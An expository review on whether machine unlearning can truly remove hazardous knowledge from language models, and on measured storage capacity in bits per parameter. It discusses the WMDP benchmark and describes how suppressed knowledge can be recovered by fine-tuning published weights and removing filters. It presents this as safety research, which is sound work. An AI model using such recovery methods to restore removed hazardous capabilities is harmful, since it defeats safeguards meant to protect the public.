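# What capacity limits imply about whether dangerous knowledge can be removed from trained models

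## What does it mean for a model to hold dangerous knowledge, and for that knowledge to be removed?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, which lets people demand that a company delete their data. Researchers have since applied it to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They dispute how well it works for this purpose, because a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. A separate line of research measures how much information a language model can contain. If that amount is limited, the limit should help us work out what can stay hidden in a model.

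### Parameters, training and bits

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter, and a small model today has a few billion of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as a process in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen body of data to adapt the model to a task or a manner of answering.

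Both stages of training change the same numbers, the model's weights. The model stores no separate copy of its training text, so whatever it retains of that text is in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research indicating that a model learns most of its core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find this knowledge hard to remove afterward.

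Nobody can read a fact directly from a model's weights, so it isn't obvious what it means for the weights to "hold" one. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) offers a useful way to think about this. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training data gave that year throughout. The weights carry information about the founding year if, and only if, they would then have come out predictably different, beyond the ordinary randomness of training.

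A model that doesn't hold a fact in this sense can still use it when the prompt contains it, because the model's weights give it the ability to read the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with certain biology texts filtered out, and found that the models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

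The unit of such information is the bit, which settles a choice between two equally likely options. Two bits settle a choice among four, and each further bit doubles the number of options. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applies this to the founding year of an institution. If the year plausibly lies between 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 candidates. Nine bits can distinguish 512 options, so picking out the right year takes about 9 bits.

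The figure depends on what the model already knows or can infer. A model that could place the institution in the twentieth century would have only 100 candidate years to choose from and would need fewer than 7 more bits. General knowledge reduces the number of bits needed to store a fact, but some of the information can't be supplied by reasoning. Capacity is the total amount of information a model can hold, usually given in bits per parameter; Li cites estimates of roughly 2 to 4.

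### Facts and skills

That remainder separates facts from skills. The year an obscure student contest began can't be derived from anything else, so a model must store it to answer correctly. A skill such as parsing a sentence uses one procedure for endless inputs, and a better training recipe can fit that procedure into fewer parameters.

Li found a sign of this difference by comparing models of different ages. Earlier work had reported that capability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months, so that a recent small model matches an older one ten times its size. Across 100 open-weight models, release date had no effect distinguishable from zero on how well they answered Li's questions about obscure facts, while larger models did steadily better.

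Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the difference between knowledge and skill in a model's weights. They measured how sharply the model's error changes as its weights shift, and used this to find and remove the components most involved in reciting memorized text. The edited model was worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but it kept its general logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied passage. Most people would call arithmetic a skill, so the division in the weights evidently doesn't match the intuitive one exactly.

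Dangerous knowledge includes both particular facts and competence that a person or a model could rebuild from general training in biology or programming. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give a harmless example in *Position*, a paper on the terminology of unlearning. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later make it unlearn them. After unlearning, the model may fail every question in that collection and still solve new problems better than it would have if it had never been trained on the collection. A test on the original questions would miss this transferable ability.

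### Suppression and removal

Suppression means knowledge no longer appears in a model's answers but is still in its weights. Removal means the weights no longer carry information about it. The two can look identical to someone typing questions into the model.

Much of what is called unlearning targets a model's answers. Yoon and colleagues sort the methods by intent. Some lower the probability of particular outputs, some scramble the model's internal signals when a forbidden topic comes up, and others overwrite one answer with another or train the model to reply that it does not know. Filters placed around a model leave its weights unchanged. All of these may be useful, but none guarantees a model practically indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data, which is the only result Yoon and colleagues would call "unlearning."

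*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between suppressed behavior and true forgetting, where the knowledge is weakened inside the model but not erased. The survey calls true forgetting in large models an open challenge. Removal can therefore be a matter of degree, which is one reason to measure knowledge in a unit such as the bit.

Comparison with a retrained model and Deeb and Roger's question about the weights usually lead to the same conclusion, but not always. If the same fact also appears in documents that nobody asked to delete, the retrained model will still answer correctly, and Yoon and colleagues accept that outcome. By Deeb and Roger's standard, the fact is still in the model. Their standard seems more relevant to dangerous knowledge, since a person bent on misuse does not care which document the model learned from. However, it applies only to facts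 a model could not practically guess, so it is of little use for skills, which the comparison with a retrained model does cover.

Unlearning methods generally use a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. In a privacy case the forget set may be a definite list of records, but no such list exists for hazardous knowledge, so researchers have to assemble a substitute. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected biology papers and material from code repositories as forget sets and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Their unlearned model kept its knowledge of college-level biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which they had not meant to remove.

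The same difficulty arises in areas unrelated to weapons. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model from reproducing particular songs and books. One way of choosing the forget set nearly eliminated reproduction of the requested passages, but it also suppressed passages outside the request and, in some models, damaged general ability.

### The WMDP benchmark

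Li and colleagues also built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the test that most of this research relies on. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The version in the 2024 paper has 4,157 questions; the one described in *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, has 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology. An unlearning method does well if accuracy on WMDP falls toward 25%, the score of random guessing, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stays the same. In the 2024 paper's trial on a model with seven billion parameters, biology accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

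The benchmark is a proxy because a public list of dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. Specialists instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or is one component of it. At least two experts checked each question, and the team removed anything reviewers flagged as sensitive. *DETER* (2026), a study of training methods meant to resist tampering, uses medical knowledge as its proxy, which is less closely related to weapons.

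Li and colleagues tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each time, accuracy on the withheld questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This is reasonable support for using the public questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, though it rests on two models, one subject and one unlearning method.

A model with a high score on WMDP is not necessarily dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A model can also get a middling score without knowing much. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Deeb and Roger objected that some WMDP questions test skills and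 others draw on the same piece of information, so they made a filtered version.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues (2024) write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference is reasonable for a model that was never trained on the material, but much weaker for one deliberately trained to score low, because suppressing knowledge produces the same low score as lacking it. Yoon and colleagues therefore class WMDP as a measure of suppression. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public.

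### Why published weights matter most

For a model that stays on its developer's servers, suppression may be enough. The developer can filter what users send and what the model returns, watch for misuse, and withdraw a version that proves harmful. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, when outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and no one can recall those copies.

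Anyone who has a model's weights can switch off the filters around it and train it further. *DETER* notes that they can even train it directly on the subject the developer tried to suppress. A person with modest means can then recover knowledge that was hidden rather than removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that advanced open-weight models are only several months behind proprietary ones in capability.

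Removing dangerous knowledge would not make a model permanently safe. Casper and colleagues observe that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, and a model that has lost a subject can learn it again from the same sources. But removal does change what an attacker has to do. If the knowledge is only suppressed, a little training may restore far more of it than the training data contains, whereas if it has been removed, the attacker has to find the material and supply it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining that data is a real bottleneck.

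### Three inferences from capacity

Capacity enters the argument through three inferences, which rest on different assumptions.

A model cannot hold more information than its capacity allows. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters can hold at most 14 billion bits, enough for about one and a half billion founding years at 9 bits each. Li reverses this inference, estimating a model's size from the number of rare facts it can recall, to within a factor of about three either way. Capacity also limits how much hazardous material a model can hold, but the limit applies to the total and does not determine which facts make up that total. It therefore constrains dangerous knowledge only if that knowledge is large compared with the space available.

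**Displacement.** If a model is full, it must lose old content to gain new, so enough harmless training might push the hazardous material out. Li's account gives this some support, since it treats facts, procedures and command of language as sharing one limited set of parameters, so that using fewer for one leaves more for the others. But this would work only if the model were actually full and the new material overwrote the dangerous content in particular. The new material might as easily overwrite something else or lead the model to store what it has more compactly.

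If a model regains knowledge without being retaught it, that knowledge must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger base their test of unlearning on this reasoning. They take a model that has apparently lost a set of unrelated facts, train it on some of them, and check whether it recovers the others. The training carries no information about those others, so if they return, the information that identifies the right answers must have come from the model. This inference needs no estimate of bits per parameter, and it would hold even for a model that used little of its capacity. It does require that the model could not guess the recovered knowledge or derive it from the training data, which is plausible for founding years but doubtful for skills. Deeb and Roger therefore also require that the same training produce no gain in a model that never learned any of the facts. The test cannot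 establish that knowledge was removed, because a better method might recover knowledge that this training did not.

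## How many bits can a language model store per parameter?

Any argument that a model is too small to hold some body of knowledge, or too full to keep it, requires a figure for the model's capacity. Computers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, so a model with seven billion parameters can hold at most 7 billion × 16 = 112 billion bits, however it is trained. Measured capacities are far lower, mostly between 1 and 4 bits per parameter.

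A model's storage capacity is hard to measure with ordinary text because nobody knows how much information a web page contains or how much of it the model could predict without having stored it. Researchers therefore generate data with a known information content, train models on it and calculate how much each model has stored.

### Facts in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, started the current line of work with biographies of imaginary people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender, then turned these into short English biographies with varied wording. The birth date comes from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, giving 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits. The employer is one of 263, which adds another 8 bits. The six attributes total about 47.6 bits per person. The biographies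 also mention the city where each person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no bits.

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Those probabilities show how much it has learned. A model that has learned nothing about a person can do no better than give each of the 200 possible birth cities a probability of 1/200, so it is missing all 7.6 bits needed to specify the city. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half is missing 1 bit and has learned the other 6.6. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the learned bits over all attributes and people, add the bits needed to specify which of 160 million possible names occur in the data, and divide by the number of parameters. They ignore how well the model predicts the connecting words, since these carry no facts.

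In an example dataset of one million people, each name takes about 7.3 bits to specify and each set of attributes takes about 47.6 bits, so the dataset holds roughly 55 million bits. A model with 27 million parameters that learned all of it would store about 2 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters and showed them each fact 1,000 times. Peak storage was slightly above 2 bits per parameter regardless of the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. When a dataset needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it.

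An exposure is one occasion on which a model sees a fact in training. A reworded biography of the same person counts as another exposure, so 1,000 exposures do not require 1,000 passes over the same text. With only 100 exposures per fact, peak storage dropped to about 1 bit per parameter.

The network's design had a modest effect on capacity. With 1,000 exposures, the Llama and Mistral designs stored close to 2 bits per parameter, and so did models without feed-forward layers, where many researchers think facts are mainly stored. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. With 32 sub-networks per layer, the model used about 9% of its parameters on any one token, but its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's.

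Low-quality data reduced capacity much more. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text was biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the model would see once or not at all. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the model's capacity for them was 20 times lower than without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the junk. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity. Putting a special token in front of each useful passage, as a web address might mark a page from an encyclopedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

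The junk slowed the learning of everything else, but it took up little capacity because the model learned almost nothing from it. A model can therefore store far less than its capacity, so a low count of stored bits does not show that it is full. Web text probably resembles the junk condition more than the clean one, at least for rare facts.

Users also can't retrieve some of the stored bits. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether their models could use what they had stored by fine-tuning them on questions about half of the people and then asking about the other half. The models could answer from most of their stored knowledge, provided that the biographies had varied in wording. In earlier work, they had found that a model trained on a single fixed wording could recite its biographies but answer almost no questions about them. Models trained that way in the 2024 measurements still stored nearly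 2 bits per parameter. So a model can store close to as many facts as its capacity allows and still fail nearly every question about them, even when no one has tried to suppress them.

### Precision

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding from 16 bits to 8 after training barely reduced how much knowledge models could store, even at their peak of 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of what an 8-bit number can hold. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter, and they suggested that doing better might require training in low precision.

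*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested that suggestion with the same kind of biographies and models of up to 50 million parameters. The 25-million-parameter model stored 1.72 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. When it was trained with 4-bit weights from the start, it stored 1.00 bits per parameter, or 1.23 with a better learning rate schedule (the plan for how large each weight update is during training). Rounding the finished 16-bit model to 4 bits left less than 0.2 bits per parameter.

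The lowest precision tested was ternary weights, which can take only three values and so hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits each. Under the standard schedule, the ternary models with 25 and 50 million parameters ended with 9% and 6% of the capacity of their 16-bit counterparts. Ternary weights can store more than this. Both models had first learned more and then lost most of it late in training, and a schedule that spent less time at certain learning rates brought both to about a quarter of the 16-bit figure.

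The collapse also shows a weakness in the measurement. Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined collapsed models token by token and found that the whole increase in error came from the month of birth, which these models had never learned to predict. The models had come to assign very high probabilities to wrong months. Because the formula adds up errors over all attributes, this cancelled bits that the models still held about other things. Their predictions of names and of the day and year of birth had not changed, and a compression-based measure showed no drop. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much of the apparent loss is a real loss of knowledge.

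### Random strings

Biographies give a count of facts, but a model that learns them also stores other things, including the way the sentences go. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted to count everything a model holds about its particular training data and to leave out what it has learned about general patterns. They call the first part unintended memorization and the second generalization, and define the first as

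H(X|Θ) − H(X|Θ,Θ̂)

X is the training data, Θ is the general process that produced the data, and Θ̂ is the trained model. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe something to a person who already knows whatever is to the right of the bar. H(X|Θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the data to someone who knows only the general process, and H(X|Θ,Θ̂) is the number needed if that person also has the trained model. If the second number is smaller, the model must contain information about these particular examples that knowledge of the process does not provide.

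Entropies are averages over all possible outcomes, so nobody can calculate them for one model and one text. Morris and colleagues estimate them from code lengths. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can also be used to compress it. If the model gives a text the probability p, arithmetic coding can write that text in about −log₂ p bits, so more probable texts get shorter codes. The estimate of memorization is the text's code length without the trained model minus its code length with it.

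For real text, the code length without the trained model has to come from a second model standing in for Θ, and the result depends on which model is used. Random strings avoid this problem. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 symbols. Choosing one of 2,048 symbols takes 11 bits, so a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The strings contain no patterns to learn, and knowing one doesn't help predict another. If the trained model can encode a string in 100 bits, it has memorized 704 − 100 = 604 bits of it.

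Researchers measure capacity by training models on larger and larger collections of strings and adding up the memorized bits. The total grows with the data at first, because a model can memorize a small collection completely. Eventually it levels off, and the highest total is the capacity. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the experiment on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. One adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits from a collection that held 1.4 million, 620,000 again from one that held 2.9 million, and 653,000 from one that held 5.8 million. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 strings the models had never seen and found less than a quarter of a bit of apparent memorization in each.

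Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure was 3.51 at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the precision doubles the theoretical ceiling but increased the amount stored by only 9%, so the ceiling was evidently not the limiting factor. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6.

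Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because better training might fit more in. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, each doubling of the training time was still adding bits, but only a few percent more.

Capacity also depended on where the parameters were in the network. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about 37,000 parameters each. An adapter attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 2.03 bits per parameter. One attached to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06. This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can do without feed-forward layers, though training a network from scratch allows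 information to be stored in more places than training an adapter on a frozen one. The frozen model's existing knowledge did not increase the adapters' capacity. They stored slightly more when attached to a network with random weights, once Tan and colleagues let training adjust the scale of the network's outputs.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.78 bits per parameter on random data, for another family of small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models). It warns that its totals are the most those models stored on the dataset sizes tried, not an upper bound for the architecture. The same caveat applies to the larger numbers.

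### Does capacity grow faster than the number of parameters?

All these measurements suggest that doubling the parameters roughly doubles the capacity. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues seem to contradict this in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026). They trained models on random three-part facts, in the style of "Paris, capital of, France". Each dataset had three relations and up to 16,640 entities, and every entity had its own token. A model passed only if its top-ranked answer was correct for every fact.

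Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could pass on each of 11 datasets, which ranged from 45 to 49,920 facts. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. They trained for up to 40,000 exposures per fact, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li, and used an automated search to tune the learning rate and several other settings. They also fed the model the entire dataset at every step, because unlucky random samples had set training back.

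While the number of facts grew more than a thousandfold, the required width went only from about 3 to 19. The best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where d is the width, N the number of facts and ln the natural logarithm. For large datasets, this means that doubling the number of facts adds about 2 to the width. A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law, but it took the largest datasets to rule out the power law. Up to 6,240 facts, the test could not reject it.

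The required width depended heavily on tuning. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update), as earlier researchers had, the width grew roughly as N to the power of 0.75, so the number of weights in the layers grew faster than the number of facts.

Adding layers increased capacity less than adding width did. At a fixed width of 8, a model with one layer could memorize 730 facts, while a model with 16 layers could memorize 4,850. The deeper models needed most of their allotted training time to memorize that many, so they might have memorized more with longer training.

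Most of the parameters in these models are outside the layers, in an embedding table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the table grew with the data. Following a common convention, they left it out of their main parameter count. The logarithmic growth is in width, not in the total number of parameters, so it doesn't show that a slightly larger model could hold vastly more. If it did, a figure in bits per parameter would mean little.

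This omits the embedding table, which matters for the largest dataset. Each of its 49,920 facts is a choice among 16,640 entities, or about 14 bits, so the dataset carries about 700,000 bits. The layers of the smallest successful model contain 4,617 weights. If they held all the facts, each weight would have to store 152 bits, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. The embedding table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers each, or about 316,000 parameters, which is 99% of the model's total. Dividing 700,000 bits by all the parameters gives 2.18 bits per parameter.

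Basareh and colleagues make the same calculation for every dataset. The six largest give between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found with a different kind of data. The five smallest give between 0.72 and 1.80. The full count shows signs of levelling off, and the statistical test rejects the two curves they tried that keep rising.

They also varied the vocabulary while holding the number of facts at 9,216. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the model needed a width of 6. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was much smaller and the model needed a width of 45. Counting all parameters, the first model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter, almost entirely in the table. The second had only a quarter of its parameters in the table and stored the facts in its layers instead, yet its bits per parameter hardly changed, at about 1.8.

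Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explain how a narrow model can do this. They prove that a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of subjects is enough if each subject's row in the embedding table contains the answers to all questions about that subject. The layers then only have to select the answer to the question being asked. In experiments, they froze the feed-forward part of a trained model, replaced the subjects' rows with suitable rows for a new set of facts, and got correct answers without further training. They note that their construction needs about as many parameters in total as one that stores the facts in the layers.

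An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and spells most names with several tokens, so its table does not grow with the number of facts it learns. Basareh and colleagues say they have not tested whether logarithmic growth would continue in such a model. Their result is therefore weak evidence that deployed models store far more bits per parameter than earlier work suggested.

### What theory permits

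Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorize one label for each of N inputs with roughly √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that it sometimes needs that many. By that rule, memorizing four times as many facts would take only twice as many parameters.

However, storing the same labels in fewer parameters requires more bits per parameter. A million inputs, each with a yes-or-no label, can be labeled in 2^1,000,000 ways. A network that can learn any of these labelings needs a different setting of its weights for each, so the weights must hold at least a million bits. If there are only about 1,000 parameters, each must hold about 1,000 bits. Kajitsuka and Sato note that in their construction, the precision of each parameter also grows roughly as √N, where N is the number of inputs, and the total number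 of bits grows in proportion to N. At a fixed precision of 16 bits, a million labels need at least 62,500 parameters, and this minimum doubles when the number of labels doubles.

Their theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof constructs these weights, and training might never find them. It also assumes that the inputs are clearly distinct. Without some such assumption, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N, even with unlimited precision.

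Other theoretical work finds proportional growth directly. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer needs parameters in proportion to the number of different contexts times the vocabulary size. This task is harder than Kajitsuka and Sato's, because the model has to reproduce a probability for every possible next token rather than one label. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows how to construct feed-forward layers that store F facts with parameters proportional to F log F. Since F facts with F possible answers carry F log₂ F bits, this is again a constant number of bits per parameter, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor.

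Theorists have calculated how many bits per weight a very simple kind of memory can store. A linear associative memory is a single d × d grid of weights that turns each input into a score for every possible answer. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) shows that it can store n associations up to the point where d² = 2n log n. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) independently reaches the same threshold with methods from statistical physics. Each association picks one answer out of n and so carries log₂ n bits, which gives about 0.72 bits per weight. The mathematics allows the weights unlimited precision, so the limit here comes from interference between the stored associations.

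### How the figures fit together

| Work | What it counts | Parameters included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | bits of fact in biographies | all, except table rows for unused tokens | about 2 per parameter at 1,000 exposures, about 1 at 100 |
| Morris and colleagues | all bits memorized from random strings | all | about 3.6 per parameter |
| Basareh and colleagues | facts memorized without a single error | layers only | width grows with log N |
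| Basareh and colleagues, full count | the same facts, in bits | all | 2.04 to 2.19 per parameter for the larger datasets |
| Kajitsuka and Sato | labels that some setting of the weights could store | all, with precision that grows | about √N parameters, about N bits in total |

These results don't contradict one another once they are all converted to bits and every parameter is counted. The cause of the remaining gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter is not settled. The data may explain part of it. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English phrasing, which Allen-Zhu and Li don't count, whereas every token of a random string counts toward the total. Differences in training length could explain some of the rest, given how much Tan and colleagues' measurements rose with longer training.

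Every measured figure is the maximum reached under one way of training, so it shows only that a model can hold at least that much. The only firm upper limit for a model of any design is precision times the number of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, using 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 2 raises the total from 14 billion bits to about 25 billion, still far below the upper limit of 112 billion at 16 bits per parameter. An argument that some body of knowledge could not fit in a model has to use this upper limit, because the measured values can show only that it would not fit under any training that researchers have tried.

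The figures also don't measure how much a deployed model contains. They come from experiments that train small networks to store as much as possible, using clean data repeated hundreds or thousands of times. Many facts appear only a few times in a commercial model's training data, among a great deal of other text, and developers train the model to perform tasks rather than to store as much as it can. Two models with the same skill can differ in how much they have memorized. Tan and colleagues trained identical adapters on three-digit addition until they were equally accurate. The adapter trained to imitate worked answers stored about three times as much information about its training examples as the one trained by reinforcement, which rewards a model for correct answers it produces itself.

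Finally, the experiments that count bits use a model's predictions, so the count misses suppressed knowledge, as a benchmark score does. If an unlearned model gives a fact a very low probability, the count for that fact falls to zero.

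## How large is dangerous knowledge beside a model's capacity?

A capacity limit prevents a model from holding a body of knowledge only if that knowledge needs more bits than the model can store. Suppose, for illustration, that a subject consists of a million unrelated facts of 50 bits each, or 50 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, so the subject would fill about 0.36% of its capacity. A model with 100 million parameters can hold 200 million bits, and the same subject would fill 25% of it.

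The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Share of a 7-billion-parameter model | Share of a 100-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| A million facts, 50 bits each, 2 bits per parameter | 0.36% | 25% |
| 9 bits per fact, as for a founding year | 0.06% | 4.5% |
| Ten million facts | 3.6% | 250% |
| 1 bit per parameter | 0.71% | 50% |
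| 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.20% | 14% |
| 16 bits per parameter, the hard limit at that precision | 0.04% | 3.1% |
| 0.05 bits per parameter | 14% | 1,000% |

The last row corresponds to what Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned from useful facts that they saw 100 times among a lot of junk, not to a limit on what a model can hold. It may be more accurate than the other rows for rare facts on the web.

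The number of facts and the size of each are harder to estimate than the bits per parameter. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a whole biography with six attributes takes roughly 50 bits. A random passport number takes many more bits than a person's gender, yet each counts as one fact. Storing the answers to a test would also take far less capacity than understanding its subject. Recording which of four options is correct takes 2 bits, so an answer key to the 3,668 questions in the later version of the WMDP benchmark would take about 7,300 bits, less than a millionth of what the larger model can hold.

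Estimates for general knowledge also differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a model with seven billion parameters could store all of it. Their figure, less than 0.7 bits per word, is an informed guess. Li cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in a different collection, the database Wikidata, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

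### How far into the rare facts do models reach?

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes test how much obscure knowledge models of different sizes have. The 1,400 questions are divided equally into seven tiers of obscurity. Li drew 557 from Wikidata, many about the years institutions were founded, and 345 are about the work of individual computer scientists. Li set the tiers using six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model can answer it and the second cannot. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six could answer.

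Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted the line

A = α log₁₀ N + β

where A is average accuracy over the tiers, N is the number of parameters in billions, and α and β are constants. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The fit has an R² of 0.910, which means that size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. On the third tier, models with fewer than a billion parameters scored close to zero, while the best of the largest models reached 97%.

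Accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, even though capacity rises in proportion to size. Li attributes this to the distribution of facts in web text, where a few appear very often and a vast number hardly at all, so each step further into the tail takes in many more facts than the one before. Part of the straight line also comes from the design of the test. Each open-weight reference model is roughly 4 to 15 times the size of the one before, and every tier counts equally, so a model that grows by such a factor should gain about one tier's worth of score. This makes the R² less impressive, although Li cites earlier work that found the same logarithmic pattern within a single family of models.

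For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Comparing the size of dangerous knowledge with such a model's capacity should therefore probably use the total.

The relationship is loose for any single model. When Li uses the formula to estimate a model's size from its score, the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. On the fitted line, that corresponds to about 8 percentage points of accuracy, so two models of the same size can differ noticeably in how many rare facts they know. Above a trillion parameters, the line is based on only two model sizes.

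Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reproduced the first version of the study in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found more serious problems. The code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper and code in about four days, and agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers, leaves out 89 flawed questions and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

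The finding that recall at a fixed size has not improved over time is much more robust. In the revised version, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The finding also held in the original data when Sturb and LawrenceC controlled for vendor and model family, left out the open-weight reference models, or changed the scoring.

### Reasoning improves at a fixed size

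Over the same period, small models became much better at reasoning. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) refers to capability per parameter as capability density. Among the best open models, it doubled about every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Li calculates that if recall of rare facts had kept pace, accuracy on the probes would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, ten times the measured rate.

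Li also compared published scores on other tests, holding model size fixed. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, rose 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had usable scores.

Individual small models show the same split between reasoning and knowledge. The three-billion-parameter model in *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) matches or beats several open models with 30 to 560 billion parameters on reasoning tests, but it falls further behind the strongest large models on tests of broad knowledge. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch for mathematics, that reasons well but may struggle with knowledge of the mathematical literature. VibeThinker-3B's predecessor, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), trailed the leading models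 by 20 to 40 points on GPQA, and the paper suggests that small size may limit encyclopedic knowledge. GPQA is a poor test of that idea, because in Li's comparison GPQA scores have risen quickly without any growth in model size.

### What the ceiling can rule out

A capacity ceiling can show that a small model lacks most of a very large collection of rare facts. Suppose the collection holds a billion unrelated facts of 9 bits each. A model with 100 million parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 1.6 billion bits. That is enough for about 178 million of the facts, even if the model stores nothing else, so it must lack more than four-fifths of the collection. At a more realistic 2 bits per parameter, it would have room for about 22 million.

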